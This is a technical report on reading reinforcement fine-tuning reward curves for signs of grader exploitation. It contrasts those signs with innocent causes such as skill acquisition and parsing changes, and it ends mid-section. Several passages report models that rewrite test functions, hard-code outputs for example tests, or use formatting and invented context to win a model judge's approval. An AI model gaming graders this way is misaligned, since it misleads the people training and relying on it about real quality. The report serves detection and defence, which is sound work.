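# Reward-curve signs of grader exploitation in reinforcement fine-tuning

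## What the training curves show and what grader exploitation is

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further on a narrow task. The customer of a training service supplies prompts and a grader, rather than ideal answers for the model to copy. The grader can be a program, a text comparison or an instruction to a second language model. The model produces answers, the grader gives each one a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, recommends the method for tasks on which independent experts would agree, such as diagnosis from medical guidelines or finding the relevant passages in case law.

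A grader only approximates what the customer wants. A model can raise its score by getting better at the task or by drifting towards whatever the grader rewards by mistake, and while the job runs, the customer has mainly a few curves for telling which is happening. Growing output length is the familiar warning sign. This report covers four others: sudden jumps in reward, reward that levels off near the grader's maximum, shrinking variance across samples, and sub-scores that diverge when a grader has several parts.

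### The training loop

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the service samples a group of several answers from the current model. Sampling involves chance, so the answers usually differ. For example, one may be right and the rest wrong. The grader gives each answer a reward, normally between 0 and 1. The service then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update.

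Amazon's Bedrock service uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), according to AWS News' *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). In its standard form the calculation is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four answers to one prompt that score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group mean is 0.25, so the good answer lies 0.75 above it and each of the others 0.25 below. The squared distances average (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The good answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each bad one gets about −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares arrives at +1.5 and −0.5, which changes nothing of substance.)

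The update then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens (word fragments) of the first answer become more probable after that prompt, and those of the other three somewhat less probable. The next step repeats this with new prompts and the slightly changed model, until the data run out or the customer stops the job. OpenAI describes the same cycle for its own service, but it calls the update only "policy-gradient" and gives no formula. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for GRPO and a reasonable approximation otherwise.

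If all four answers earn the same reward, every distance from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such zero-variance groups occur when the model always fails or always succeeds on a prompt. This is why OpenAI warns that RFT cannot improve a model that has a 0% success rate or one that already scores at the top of the scale.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 exactly the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. So when the answers in a group are otherwise equal, training reinforces a quirk of wording worth a tenth of a point as strongly as a correct solution among three failures. Nothing in the formula depends on why an answer scored well, so the update is the same whether the lone 1 came from a real solution or a trick.

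### Graders and multi-graders

The basic types in OpenAI's *Graders* range from exact matching to judgement by another model. A string check compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. A text-similarity grader measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. A Python grader runs the customer's own code, which can, for example, check a chemical formula or execute a program the model has written. A model grader sends the answer and a scoring rubric to another language model, which returns a score. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the same types for Azure and adds an endpoint grader, in preview, which calls a server the customer runs. On Bedrock, customers can write rules or use an AI judge, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025).

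A multi-grader combines several of these into one reward. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. It has to give a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. A string check scores the verdict, the language model GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is

0.5 × verdict score + 0.5 × explanation score

An answer with the right verdict and a worthless explanation earns 0.5, as does one with the wrong verdict and a flawless explanation. The model trains on the total score, so training doesn't distinguish between them. OpenAI also lets customers combine scores using multiplication, minimums and several other operations. Multiplying the two scores would give both answers zero.

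### Grader exploitation

Grader exploitation, also known as reward hacking, means earning reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. Reward goes up, but true quality, which is how well an answer does what the customer wants, does not rise with it and may even fall.

Suppose a customer wants a function that returns the *n*th prime number. The grader runs the function for *n* = 2, 5 and 10, and the prompt shows those three cases as examples. The model can write a function that returns 3, 11 and 29 for these inputs and 0 for everything else, which passes every test but is useless to the customer. If the other three answers in the group are real attempts that fail because of a bug, the fake gets the advantage of +1.73.

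Simple graders are no safer than elaborate ones. One version of the string check returns 1 whenever the answer contains the reference text, so a model that replies "yes, no or needs review" to every question gets full marks. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar problem with agents (models that act by calling software tools), where a call makes no sense for the task but still passes the grader's pattern checks. A correctly formatted refund request for the wrong order would be one example.

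Some undeserved reward is not exploitation. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, and OpenAI advises against guessable tasks because they give the model credit for bad reasoning. A single lucky guess is noise, but it is hard not to call it exploitation once the model has settled on always naming the most common label in a lopsided dataset. Overfitting is a separate failure, in which the model does well on the training prompts but not on new ones, whereas an exploit can also work on new prompts.

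OpenAI suggests checking for exploitation of a model grader by comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. A model that has hacked the grader gets high scores from the grader but low scores from the experts. Expert ratings are an independent score, meaning a measure of true quality that is not used as reward and does not share the grader's flaws. The standard training curves do not include an independent score.

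### What a hosted customer can see

OpenAI reports several metrics at each training step, and Azure uses the same names for the main two. The training reward (`train_reward_mean`) is the mean grader score over all answers in the current batch. The validation reward (`valid_reward_mean`) is the mean score over answers to a fixed set of prompts that the model does not train on. With a multi-grader, each sub-grader has its own training and validation curves, which can help show whether the model is favouring one part of the grader over another. The remaining metrics cover the number of reasoning tokens the model uses before it answers, the grader's token use, timing, and the rate of grading errors.

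Training reward fluctuates between steps even when the model has not changed, because each step uses different prompts. For example, a dataset might be half easy prompts, with a 90% success rate, and half hard prompts, with a 20% success rate. A batch of eight easy prompts and two hard ones will average about 0.76, while a batch of three easy and seven hard will average about 0.41. OpenAI therefore warns that training rewards at different steps are not directly comparable.

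Validation reward avoids this problem because the prompts stay the same, but it is noisier when fewer answers are graded. OpenAI published the record of one step from a real job, with a training reward of 0.42 and a validation reward of 0.68. The two rewards come from different prompts, so the gap between them is no cause for alarm. The token counts in the same record imply 501 graded training answers and 20 validation answers. With 20 answers, sampling alone can give the mean a standard error of up to about 0.1, so small changes in the validation curve mean very little.

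A job has one grader configuration, which the service applies to both the training and validation prompts. This helps reveal overfitting because, with the scoring held constant, a gap that opens between the two reward curves must come from the prompts. It also means that an exploit that works on unseen prompts raises the validation reward along with the training reward. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, at each validation step, but keeps only the three with the highest validation reward. If an exploit raises that reward late in the run, all the remaining checkpoints may exploit the grader. A customer can avoid this by pausing the job early, which also creates a checkpoint.

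The numbers are averages, so the customer has to read the logged samples to see the actual text. At each validation step, OpenAI stores the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's outputs as a run in its evaluation product, so the customer can read what the model wrote at step 5 and at step 50. GinaLee (2025) announced an Azure equivalent in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning*, a linked evaluation that shows prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint while the job is still running.

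What each service makes available differs most in the lower rows of this table.

| Quantity | OpenAI | Azure | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Validation reward | yes | yes | with an uploaded validation set |
| Separate curves for sub-scores | yes | none documented | from the customer's own logs |
| Answers with their grades | at validation steps | at checkpoints | from the customer's own logs |
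| Within-group variance | rebuild from samples | rebuild from samples | rebuild from the customer's own logs |
| Entropy | no | no | yes |

The documented metrics of all three omit within-group variance, which is the square of the standard deviation in the advantage formula. If the log has more than one answer per prompt, a customer can estimate this variance by grouping the logged answers by prompt and computing the variance of each group's grades. An early Azure guide, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, listed a default of five answers per validation prompt and a range of one to ten. The estimate still covers only the validation prompts, because customers can't see the groups the model trained on.

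Entropy is harder to recover. It measures how spread out the model's choices of next token are, with low entropy meaning near-identical answers. Calculating it requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which logged text does not contain. Counting near-duplicates among the answers to one prompt is a crude substitute. AWS News lists entropy (`actor_entropy`) among Bedrock's training metrics, along with mean reward, response length and the size of the updates, so Bedrock users do not need to recover it.

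AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) also lists "reward statistics" and a "reward margin" between good and bad responses, and *Evaluate your RFT model* describes validation graphs for customers who upload a validation set. For SageMaker, Amazon's more hands-on training product, *Monitoring RFT training* lists the percentages of responses with high, medium and low rewards, though it rules out validation sets during training for Amazon's own Nova models. A distribution over the whole batch doesn't measure variance within groups. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, a 0-or-1 grader gives the batch the widest possible spread of rewards, but every group has zero variance.

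Bedrock has one advantage for a customer who suspects grader exploitation. It sends each training answer to a grading function in the customer's own AWS account, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*. The customer can have that function record every answer, score and sub-score, then use the records to rebuild the training groups. OpenAI's Python graders run without network access, so they have no comparable way to pass answers to the customer. Azure's endpoint grader should allow the same recording as Bedrock, but Microsoft has it in private preview.

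### The services in late 2026

OpenAI, whose metrics set the pattern, is phasing out fine-tuning. It closed fine-tuning to new users on 7 May 2026 and to organisations without recent use of a fine-tuned model on 2 July, and it will stop all new jobs on 6 January 2027. RFT has probably ended there already in practice, because it worked only with the reasoning model o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. The company also set 30 November as the end date for the evaluation product that held the logged samples.

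Existing Azure customers can continue training o4-mini until at least 16 April 2027, although Microsoft has set 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for the base version. RFT for the larger GPT-5 became generally available in May, but only to customers Microsoft approves (Microsoft, 2026). Amazon launched RFT on Bedrock in December 2025 and now also supports models with public weights, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Smaller hosts compete partly by letting customers see more of the training process. Fireworks AI's *Monitor Training* describes a dashboard where customers can open individual sampled answers while the job runs.

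## Sudden reward jumps when a model finds an exploit

When a reward curve stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply, the model has usually found a new way to earn reward, either a better method or a flaw in the grader. The curve stays flat until the model happens to produce this rare behaviour, then climbs steeply as training makes it more common.

### Finding the exploit

Training can reinforce only what the model actually produces. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the answers to a prompt, the chance that a group of G answers contains it at least once is

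1 − (1 − p)^G

because (1 − p)^G is the chance that all G answers lack it. When p is 0.001, this comes to 1.6% for a group of 16 and 6.2% for a group of 64. In all the other groups the exploit gains nothing, because it isn't there.

A training step covers many prompts, so the wait for the exploit is shorter than those percentages suggest. If the exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, about 23% of steps with 16 prompts and 16 answers per prompt will contain it at least once. With 64 answers per prompt, the figure is 64%. A starting rate of 0.1% is realistic. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-4B tampers with the tests, or tries to, in about 0.09% of its answers to programming problems that leave this loophole open. After roughly 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, its hacks outnumber its correct answers.

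Larger groups also make an exploit grow faster once the model has found it. Under the GRPO formula, a lone success in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for the group of four in the earlier example, 3.87 for a group of 16 and 7.94 for a group of 64. The update averages over the group, so a larger group dilutes each success, but it also produces successes more often, and these two effects cancel. Because the advantage is still larger, going from 16 to 64 answers roughly doubles the exploit's early growth per step.

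Reward does not jump if a model almost never produces the exploit. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute saw this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, when they used open models to reproduce a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat in its coding environments. When the prompt described three possible hacks and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. When the hacks were described only in documents from earlier training, two Olmo models still learned them, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did not. Even the Olmo models needed measures to increase exploration, including larger groups.

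### Why the spread is slow and then fast

The growth after discovery follows from a simplified model with two possible answers, the exploit with probability p and everything else with probability 1 − p. Only the exploit earns reward. A single parameter θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a small change in θ changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount.

The average reward is simply p, and its slope with respect to θ is therefore p(1 − p) as well. Plain policy gradient moves θ in proportion to that slope. Multiplying the speed of θ by its effect on p gives

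dp/dt ∝ p²(1 − p)²

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a pass/fail reward in a large group, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) sets out. The growth rate becomes

dp/dt ∝ (p(1 − p))^1.5

Both expressions are tiny when p is near zero and largest when p is one half. Under the GRPO version, an exploit that appears in half of the answers spreads about 4,000 times as fast as one that appears in one answer in a thousand. The division makes the start less slow because it enlarges the update most when successes are rare. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also describes the division as amplifying each update.

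Suppose the whole climb from 0.1% to 50% of answers takes 100 steps. Solving the two equations divides those steps as follows.

| Share of answers with the exploit | Plain policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 89 steps | 69 steps |
| 1% to 10% | 9 steps | 23 steps |
| 10% to 50% | 1 step | 8 steps |

Real GRPO runs should fall between the columns. When the exploit is so rare that most groups contain no example of it, its growth is proportional to p², as it is with the plain gradient.

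For most of this time the reward curve barely moves. An exploit in 1% of answers raises the mean by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the noise of a 20-answer validation set. The jump a customer sees is the exploit's rise from about 10% to 90% of answers, which takes 17 steps on the GRPO timetable. The exploit is much easier to catch early by reading the logged answers, though the reader still has to recognise it. A 1% exploit will almost certainly appear at least once among 501 training answers, the number in OpenAI's published example, but has only an 18% chance of appearing among the 20 validation answers.

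Like the advantage formula, these equations don't depend on whether the behaviour is honest. They give the same curve if p is the share of answers that use a correct method the model rarely tries. The shape of a jump therefore can't show on its own that a model is exploiting the grader.

Reflection AI, which trains open-weight models, has tested a more general version of this idea. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the growth of a behaviour as

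dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where π is the behaviour's share of answers, L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The remaining term, g, says how many within-group standard deviations the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives. A behaviour with positive g spreads, one with negative g shrinks, and one with g near zero stays where it was. If the behaviour alone earns reward, g is 1/√(π(1 − π)), and the equation reduces to the GRPO result above.

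The company fitted the constant on one completed run and estimated the other quantities from a few dozen scored groups before training. It could then predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and it used these predictions to suppress habits such as needless markdown formatting. A companion equation for the reward itself predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based on the best the model could already do in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. In the companion equation, reward rises in proportion to the within-group standard deviation, which makes the start gentler than in the two-answer model. The exact exponents therefore depend on the simplifications, but the same mathematics applies to both wanted and unwanted behaviour.

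### When the jump comes

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected the largest set of onset measurements so far, from 325 training runs under 33 recipes, where a recipe is the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems and left one of two loopholes open. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

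In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution, and the model could write its own `run_tests()` that passed anything. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could hard-code their answers. Like the fake prime-number function described earlier, one sampled program for counting the ways to colour a grid returned the right number for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

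The onset of hacking varied between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each, used five runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five, and repeated this for many random splits. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that saved the most hack-prone prompts for last. The average includes an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a low learning rate, most likely because its runs never reached onset, in which case the analysis records the final step as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the average error is 27%. If a customer sees a jump at step 90 in one job and then fixes the grader, a second job that is still flat at step 100 is weak evidence that the fix worked.

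Deng and colleagues' remedy is a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve each prompt, hack it or do neither. They fitted it on ten runs of the smaller model, and it predicted the larger model's median onsets with an average error of 11%.

Some settings changed onset consistently enough to detect despite this noise. Sampling more answers per prompt could make onset earlier, as the discovery arithmetic implies. Putting easy prompts first, a common choice in training, also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates the hard prompts late in the run, where few correct answers compete with the hack. Four prompt orders that they designed and selected with the simulator delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones, and the share of honest correct answers before onset rose slightly.

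In these runs, starting models with a higher hacking rate did not reliably reach onset sooner, and some took much longer. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. The company, which offers hosted training, asked a one-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. It repeated the experiment with six different words.

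| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contain it | Steps predicted by the GRPO equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 64 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 45 (used to set the scale) |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 37 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 20 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 8 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies (p(1 − p))^1.5 to Prime Intellect's starting rates. It fits well in the middle of the table and poorly for "Tuesday", where long stretches without an example would slow the real run. The lowest starting rates are also uncertain. They match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so "copper" may not really have started out rarer than "ocean".

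The two sets of results are compatible. Prime Intellect changed only the word, and with everything else fixed, a more common exploit spreads sooner. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models, which also differ in how well they solve the problems without exploiting the grader and in how readily a trick learned on one problem carries over to the next. How readily a trick carries over can matter more than how common it is at the start. In the runs with visible example tests, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common from the start, but blatant hard-coding became dominant despite being much rarer at first.

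Another of Prime Intellect's experiments suggests that an exploit spreads more slowly when the model can also improve its reward honestly. The model had to write a short text that obeyed up to nine formatting rules, and the reward combined a score for the rules with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When the score required every rule to hold at once, the model almost never earned it, and "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. With seven rules and credit for each, the model could improve gradually, and the word took 77 steps to become that common. On a task that was trivially easy from the start, it took 47. If all the answers in a group get the same honest score, the bonus alone determines which answers training reinforces. Given the spread that Deng and colleagues found, a difference of ten steps between single runs could easily be chance, but a doubling is harder to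 attribute to chance. Golechha and colleagues also got more consistent hacking after they switched to harder programming problems.

These onsets describe how often the exploit occurs, and the reward curve can look quite different. In the *SimHack* runs, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check. If a model's programs all compile and it solves 40% of the problems, its mean reward is 1.7. If it later hacks half of the problems successfully and solves another 20%, the mean rises to 2.6, which any customer would notice. But a model that goes from solving 60% to hacking 50% and solving another 10% earns 2.3 both before and after, so its reward doesn't jump at onset.

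The labels add to the mismatch. Deng and colleagues count a correct solution as a hack if it comes with a rigged test function, even though it would have earned full reward anyway. In the runs with visible examples, they don't count partly correct programs that pass the examples as hacks, although these programs receive undeserved reward.

### A judge that rewarded formatting

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a loophole that, unlike those above, nobody planted, in a set-up close to what a hosted customer might build. For a project on models that decline to answer unanswerable questions, Su compared four reward mixtures on four base models, for 16 GRPO runs. One mixture contained only questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge saw the model's answer and a reference answer, and the model earned 1 for a verdict of "correct" and 0 for anything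 else.

Fifteen runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, judged accuracy stayed near its starting level for about 400 steps, then rose from about 30% to about 95% over the next few hundred. It also rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions on which the model had never trained. GPT-4o judged those answers too, so the exploit raised the score there as well, and the gain was not the good evidence of learning that improvement on unseen questions would normally be. The exploit would raise the validation reward of a hosted job in the same way.

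Su first checked whether the responses contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the GPT-4o judge marked 47 responses (31.3%) correct, but only 10 (6.7%) passed the reference check. By Su's count, 85% of the responses that the judge accepted lacked the reference answer. The untrained model had scored 5.3% with the judge and 8.0% on the reference check, so its knowledge had not improved. On HotpotQA, the trained model scored 50.7% with the judge and 16.0% on the reference check.

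Word matching misses correct paraphrases and credits wrong answers that mention the right name. But for the untrained model, its score differed from the judge's by less than three points, and errors of that size don't explain a gap of nearly 25 points.

The 31.3% is also far below the 95% on the training curve. Su calls the lower figures a cleaner snapshot from the end of training but does not explain the difference. The score may have fallen after its peak, or the two evaluations may have differed in some other way. The exploit was large by either measure, but it is unclear whether the judge was fooled on about a third of the SimpleQA questions or nearly all of them.

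Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times to check whether the result was a fluke caused by an unreliable judge. The SimpleQA score was between 32.0% and 34.0% each time, and at least 95% of the individual grades never changed. This rules out random noise in the judge but not bias, since a biased judge would repeat the same mistakes.

The responses suggested where the bias lay. On HotpotQA, 59% had markdown headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They were also much longer. To test whether the formatting mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullet points to several models' responses without changing the answers, then judged them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When a stronger model, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", did the reformatting, the score rose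 to 20.0%.

Reformatting helped the exploiting model less. Its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points after GPT-4o's reformatting but fell by 1.3 after the stronger model's, and its HotpotQA score fell by 4 to 5 points both times. Reformatting the untrained model's answers recovers about half of the exploiting model's lead on SimpleQA and between a quarter and a half on HotpotQA. This supports a weaker claim than Su's conclusion that the high scores came entirely from formatting. The rest of the lead presumably came from something more specific to the learned style, perhaps the invented context. Su also reports no reference check for the reformatted answers, so the reformatting models may have corrected a few of them.

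Afterwards Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of worked examples and special cases, with a five-line one for checking whether two answers mean the same thing. Many later runs showed no exploitation. That is encouraging, but only one run in 16 had gone wrong before the change. At that rate, luck would become an unlikely explanation only after almost 50 clean runs, and the post does not give the number of later runs.

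### Exploitation without a jump

Other researchers have tried to produce a takeover and failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker gives the true score. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many variations. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

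In the run that the post illustrates, the gap between the flawed checker's score and the secure checker's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap did not come from exploitation, because some flawed checkers had too few tests and passed genuine attempts that had bugs.

Qwen models accounted for all the takeovers in *SimHack*, so they aren't always reluctant to hack, but EleutherAI suspects that they don't carry a general habit of hacking from one problem to another. When its researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 new ones, Qwen3 32B used the new exploits without prompting less than 5% of the time, while GPT-OSS 20B did so about 25% of the time. Yet GPT-OSS 20B was one of the models that failed to learn hacking in the UK institute's runs without hints, so neither family is safe or unsafe in every setting.

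The number of different exploits probably also affects how sudden the jump is. In *SimHack*, the same trick worked on every problem in a run, so each success made hacking more likely on all the others. If 26 exploits each work on an equal share of the problems, a model that fully adopts one of them changes its results on fewer than 4% of prompts. Twenty-six small jumps at different times would look like a gradual rise. Customers whose graders have several minor flaws, each affecting a few prompts, should expect a similar curve.

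Hacking can also decline during training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained models that could rewrite their tests and found a repeatable three-phase pattern. The models tried to hack and failed, went back to solving the problems, and later hacked successfully. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. A reward jump that subsides may therefore still have come from an exploit, and a model that stops hacking after failed attempts may try again.

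Some exploits need no discovery. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* contrasts tricks that models found by chance and then amplified with cases where a flawed metric rewarded cheating from the beginning. If a grader gives marks for confident wording and half of the model's answers already sound confident, p starts near the value at which it grows fastest. The reward then climbs from the first step, as it does when a model is learning an easy task.

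## Sudden reward jumps with innocent causes

A reward curve can stay flat and then climb steeply even when the grader has no flaw. The model may have learned a hard skill, or it may have started writing answers in a form the grader can read. Someone may have raised a limit that had been cutting answers short. A change in how reward is measured can also cause a jump without any change in the model.

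### A skill that appears after a long flat stretch

Researchers call this kind of abrupt learning "grokking", a term first used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to solve new ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a clear case in a language model. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented. In the family of puzzles used for training, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours, and a program passes only if it gets all the test tapes right.

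Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training on a pass/fail reward didn't improve it, because every answer in every group scored zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for the share of tests passed. That reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with full passes still well under 1%. They then switched to pass/fail. Full passes stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps before rising to nearly 100%. The model wrote about 350,000 programs during those 450 steps, with 48 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt.

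The growth equation for exploits gives the same shape, so the shape is not evidence of a real skill. The trained model also solved the 100 puzzles held out for testing, but this doesn't rule out an exploit, since Su's formatting exploit also worked on unseen questions. A second experiment is more convincing. The model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls, and the grader compared the predicted positions with those from a physics engine. The rate of full passes on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to 70%. Sun and colleagues then tested the trained model on problems that differed from the training set in controlled ways.

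| Test problems | Full passes after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two separately trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | near 0% |

A program that exploited the comparison would probably do so on the hard scenes too, so scores that fall steadily as the scenes get harder suggest a real skill with limits much more than an exploit.

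Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer an explanation for why a skill can arrive suddenly on tasks with many steps. In their simplified model, the chance of getting a whole task right is roughly the reliability of a single step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 90% reliability per step, a model finishes 59% of five-step tasks but only 0.9% of 45-step tasks. At 99%, it finishes 95% and 64%. A gradual nine-point gain in per-step reliability therefore raises the pass/fail reward on the 45-step tasks from almost nothing to almost two thirds.

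The shape of the overall curve then depends on the mix of tasks. If the dataset has tasks of intermediate length, the model starts earning reward at each level while it is still improving on the one below, and the curve rises fairly steadily. If the gap between levels is too wide, the curve stays flat until the model has nearly perfected the easier tasks. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen models on multiplication for 1,000 steps of GRPO and measuring held-out scores separately for each number of digits. When the gaps in difficulty were small, the score for each length began to climb shortly after the one before it, but with large gaps the next length plateaued for a long time and the hardest stayed at zero for the whole run.

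It therefore helps to plot reward separately for each difficulty level. A new skill should raise reward on the easier prompts first, whereas an exploit that works on every prompt need not follow that order and may even become dominant on the hard prompts first.

A customer can also cause a sudden reward jump without grader exploitation by changing the training data. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a graph-search task that their model never solved at first. Denser rewards and incentives for diverse answers didn't help, but after they added easier examples, the model eventually solved the hard ones. Partial credit did work for Sun and colleagues on the colour-sequence puzzles, though it failed on a harder family. The choice of easier examples also matters. Sun and colleagues found that training on a related pattern-matching family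 led to near-mastery of the target puzzles, while training on a numerical family of similar difficulty did not.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a much faster jump. The validation accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems rose from 1.2% at the start to 5.0% at step 10 and 29.7% at step 20. Verma presents this as learning that was under way before it appeared in the accuracy curve, and mentions healthy within-group variance and entropy without giving figures. The validation reward adds no independent evidence, because at all three steps it equals twice the accuracy minus one, which is the result of scoring right answers +1 and wrong ones −1.

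The model may also have been able to solve many of the problems already, but was losing marks for the way it wrote its answers. That could explain both the small number of steps, 20 compared with 450 in the Manufactoria run, and the 1.2% start, which is strikingly low for a model of this size. The parse rate would help settle this, but Verma's chapter doesn't give one.

### Answers that begin to parse

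Before a grader can score an answer it has to find it, for example in a JSON field or inside a box at the end of the working. If answers it can't read score zero, then

mean reward = share of answers that parse × mean score of those answers

Suppose answers that the grader can parse always score 0.6 on average, and the rest score 0. If parse errors fall from 40% to 5%, the reward rises from 0.36 to 0.57, even though the content of the answers is no better. The same small formatting change helps on every prompt the model can already solve, so it can spread quickly during training.

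Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They scored its answers to mathematics problems for strict accuracy, which required the right answer inside a particular wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which ignored the wrapper. The third column below shows strict accuracy divided by the share of answers in the wrapper.

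| Stage | Answers in the wrapper | Correct among those | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2% | 55% | 5.0% |
| After a short run | 53.3% | 33% | 17.5% |
| After a further 2,000 steps | 98.3% | 42% | 40.8% |

During the short training run, strict accuracy more than tripled, but wrapped answers became less likely to be right, perhaps because the few that the untrained model had wrapped were its easier ones. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so most of the early gain in strict accuracy came from formatting. During the longer run, lenient accuracy also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues count as a modest gain in reasoning. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 120 problems. With so few problems, an 11-point gain could be partly luck, but the rise in wrapped answers from 11 to 64 is far too large to be due to chance.

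Du and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect without training. They identified internal features that training had strengthened, many tied to step breaks and answer delimiters, and boosted them in the untrained model. The boosted model put 60% of its answers in the wrapper and reached a strict accuracy of 19.2%, about the same as after the short run. About 86% of the strengthening during training happened in the first 50 steps, so an early jump is more likely than a late one to come from a change in format.

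On OpenAI's service, customers can check `sample_parse_error_mean`, the rate of answers that fail to parse, for instance because they are not valid JSON. OpenAI considers a small rate normal, especially early on. If the rate drops sharply at the step where reward rises, customers can divide the mean reward by the share of answers that parsed, as in the table. If failed answers score zero and the result stays level, the reward jumped because more answers parsed.

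But a parse-error rate of zero doesn't rule out format as the cause. If the customer's own code looks for the answer in a box and the model writes it in a sentence, the code may return a score of zero without an error. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Lyu tested pairs of published models, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Lyu scored each set of outputs twice, once with extraction programs from public code and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer either in the box or in the text.

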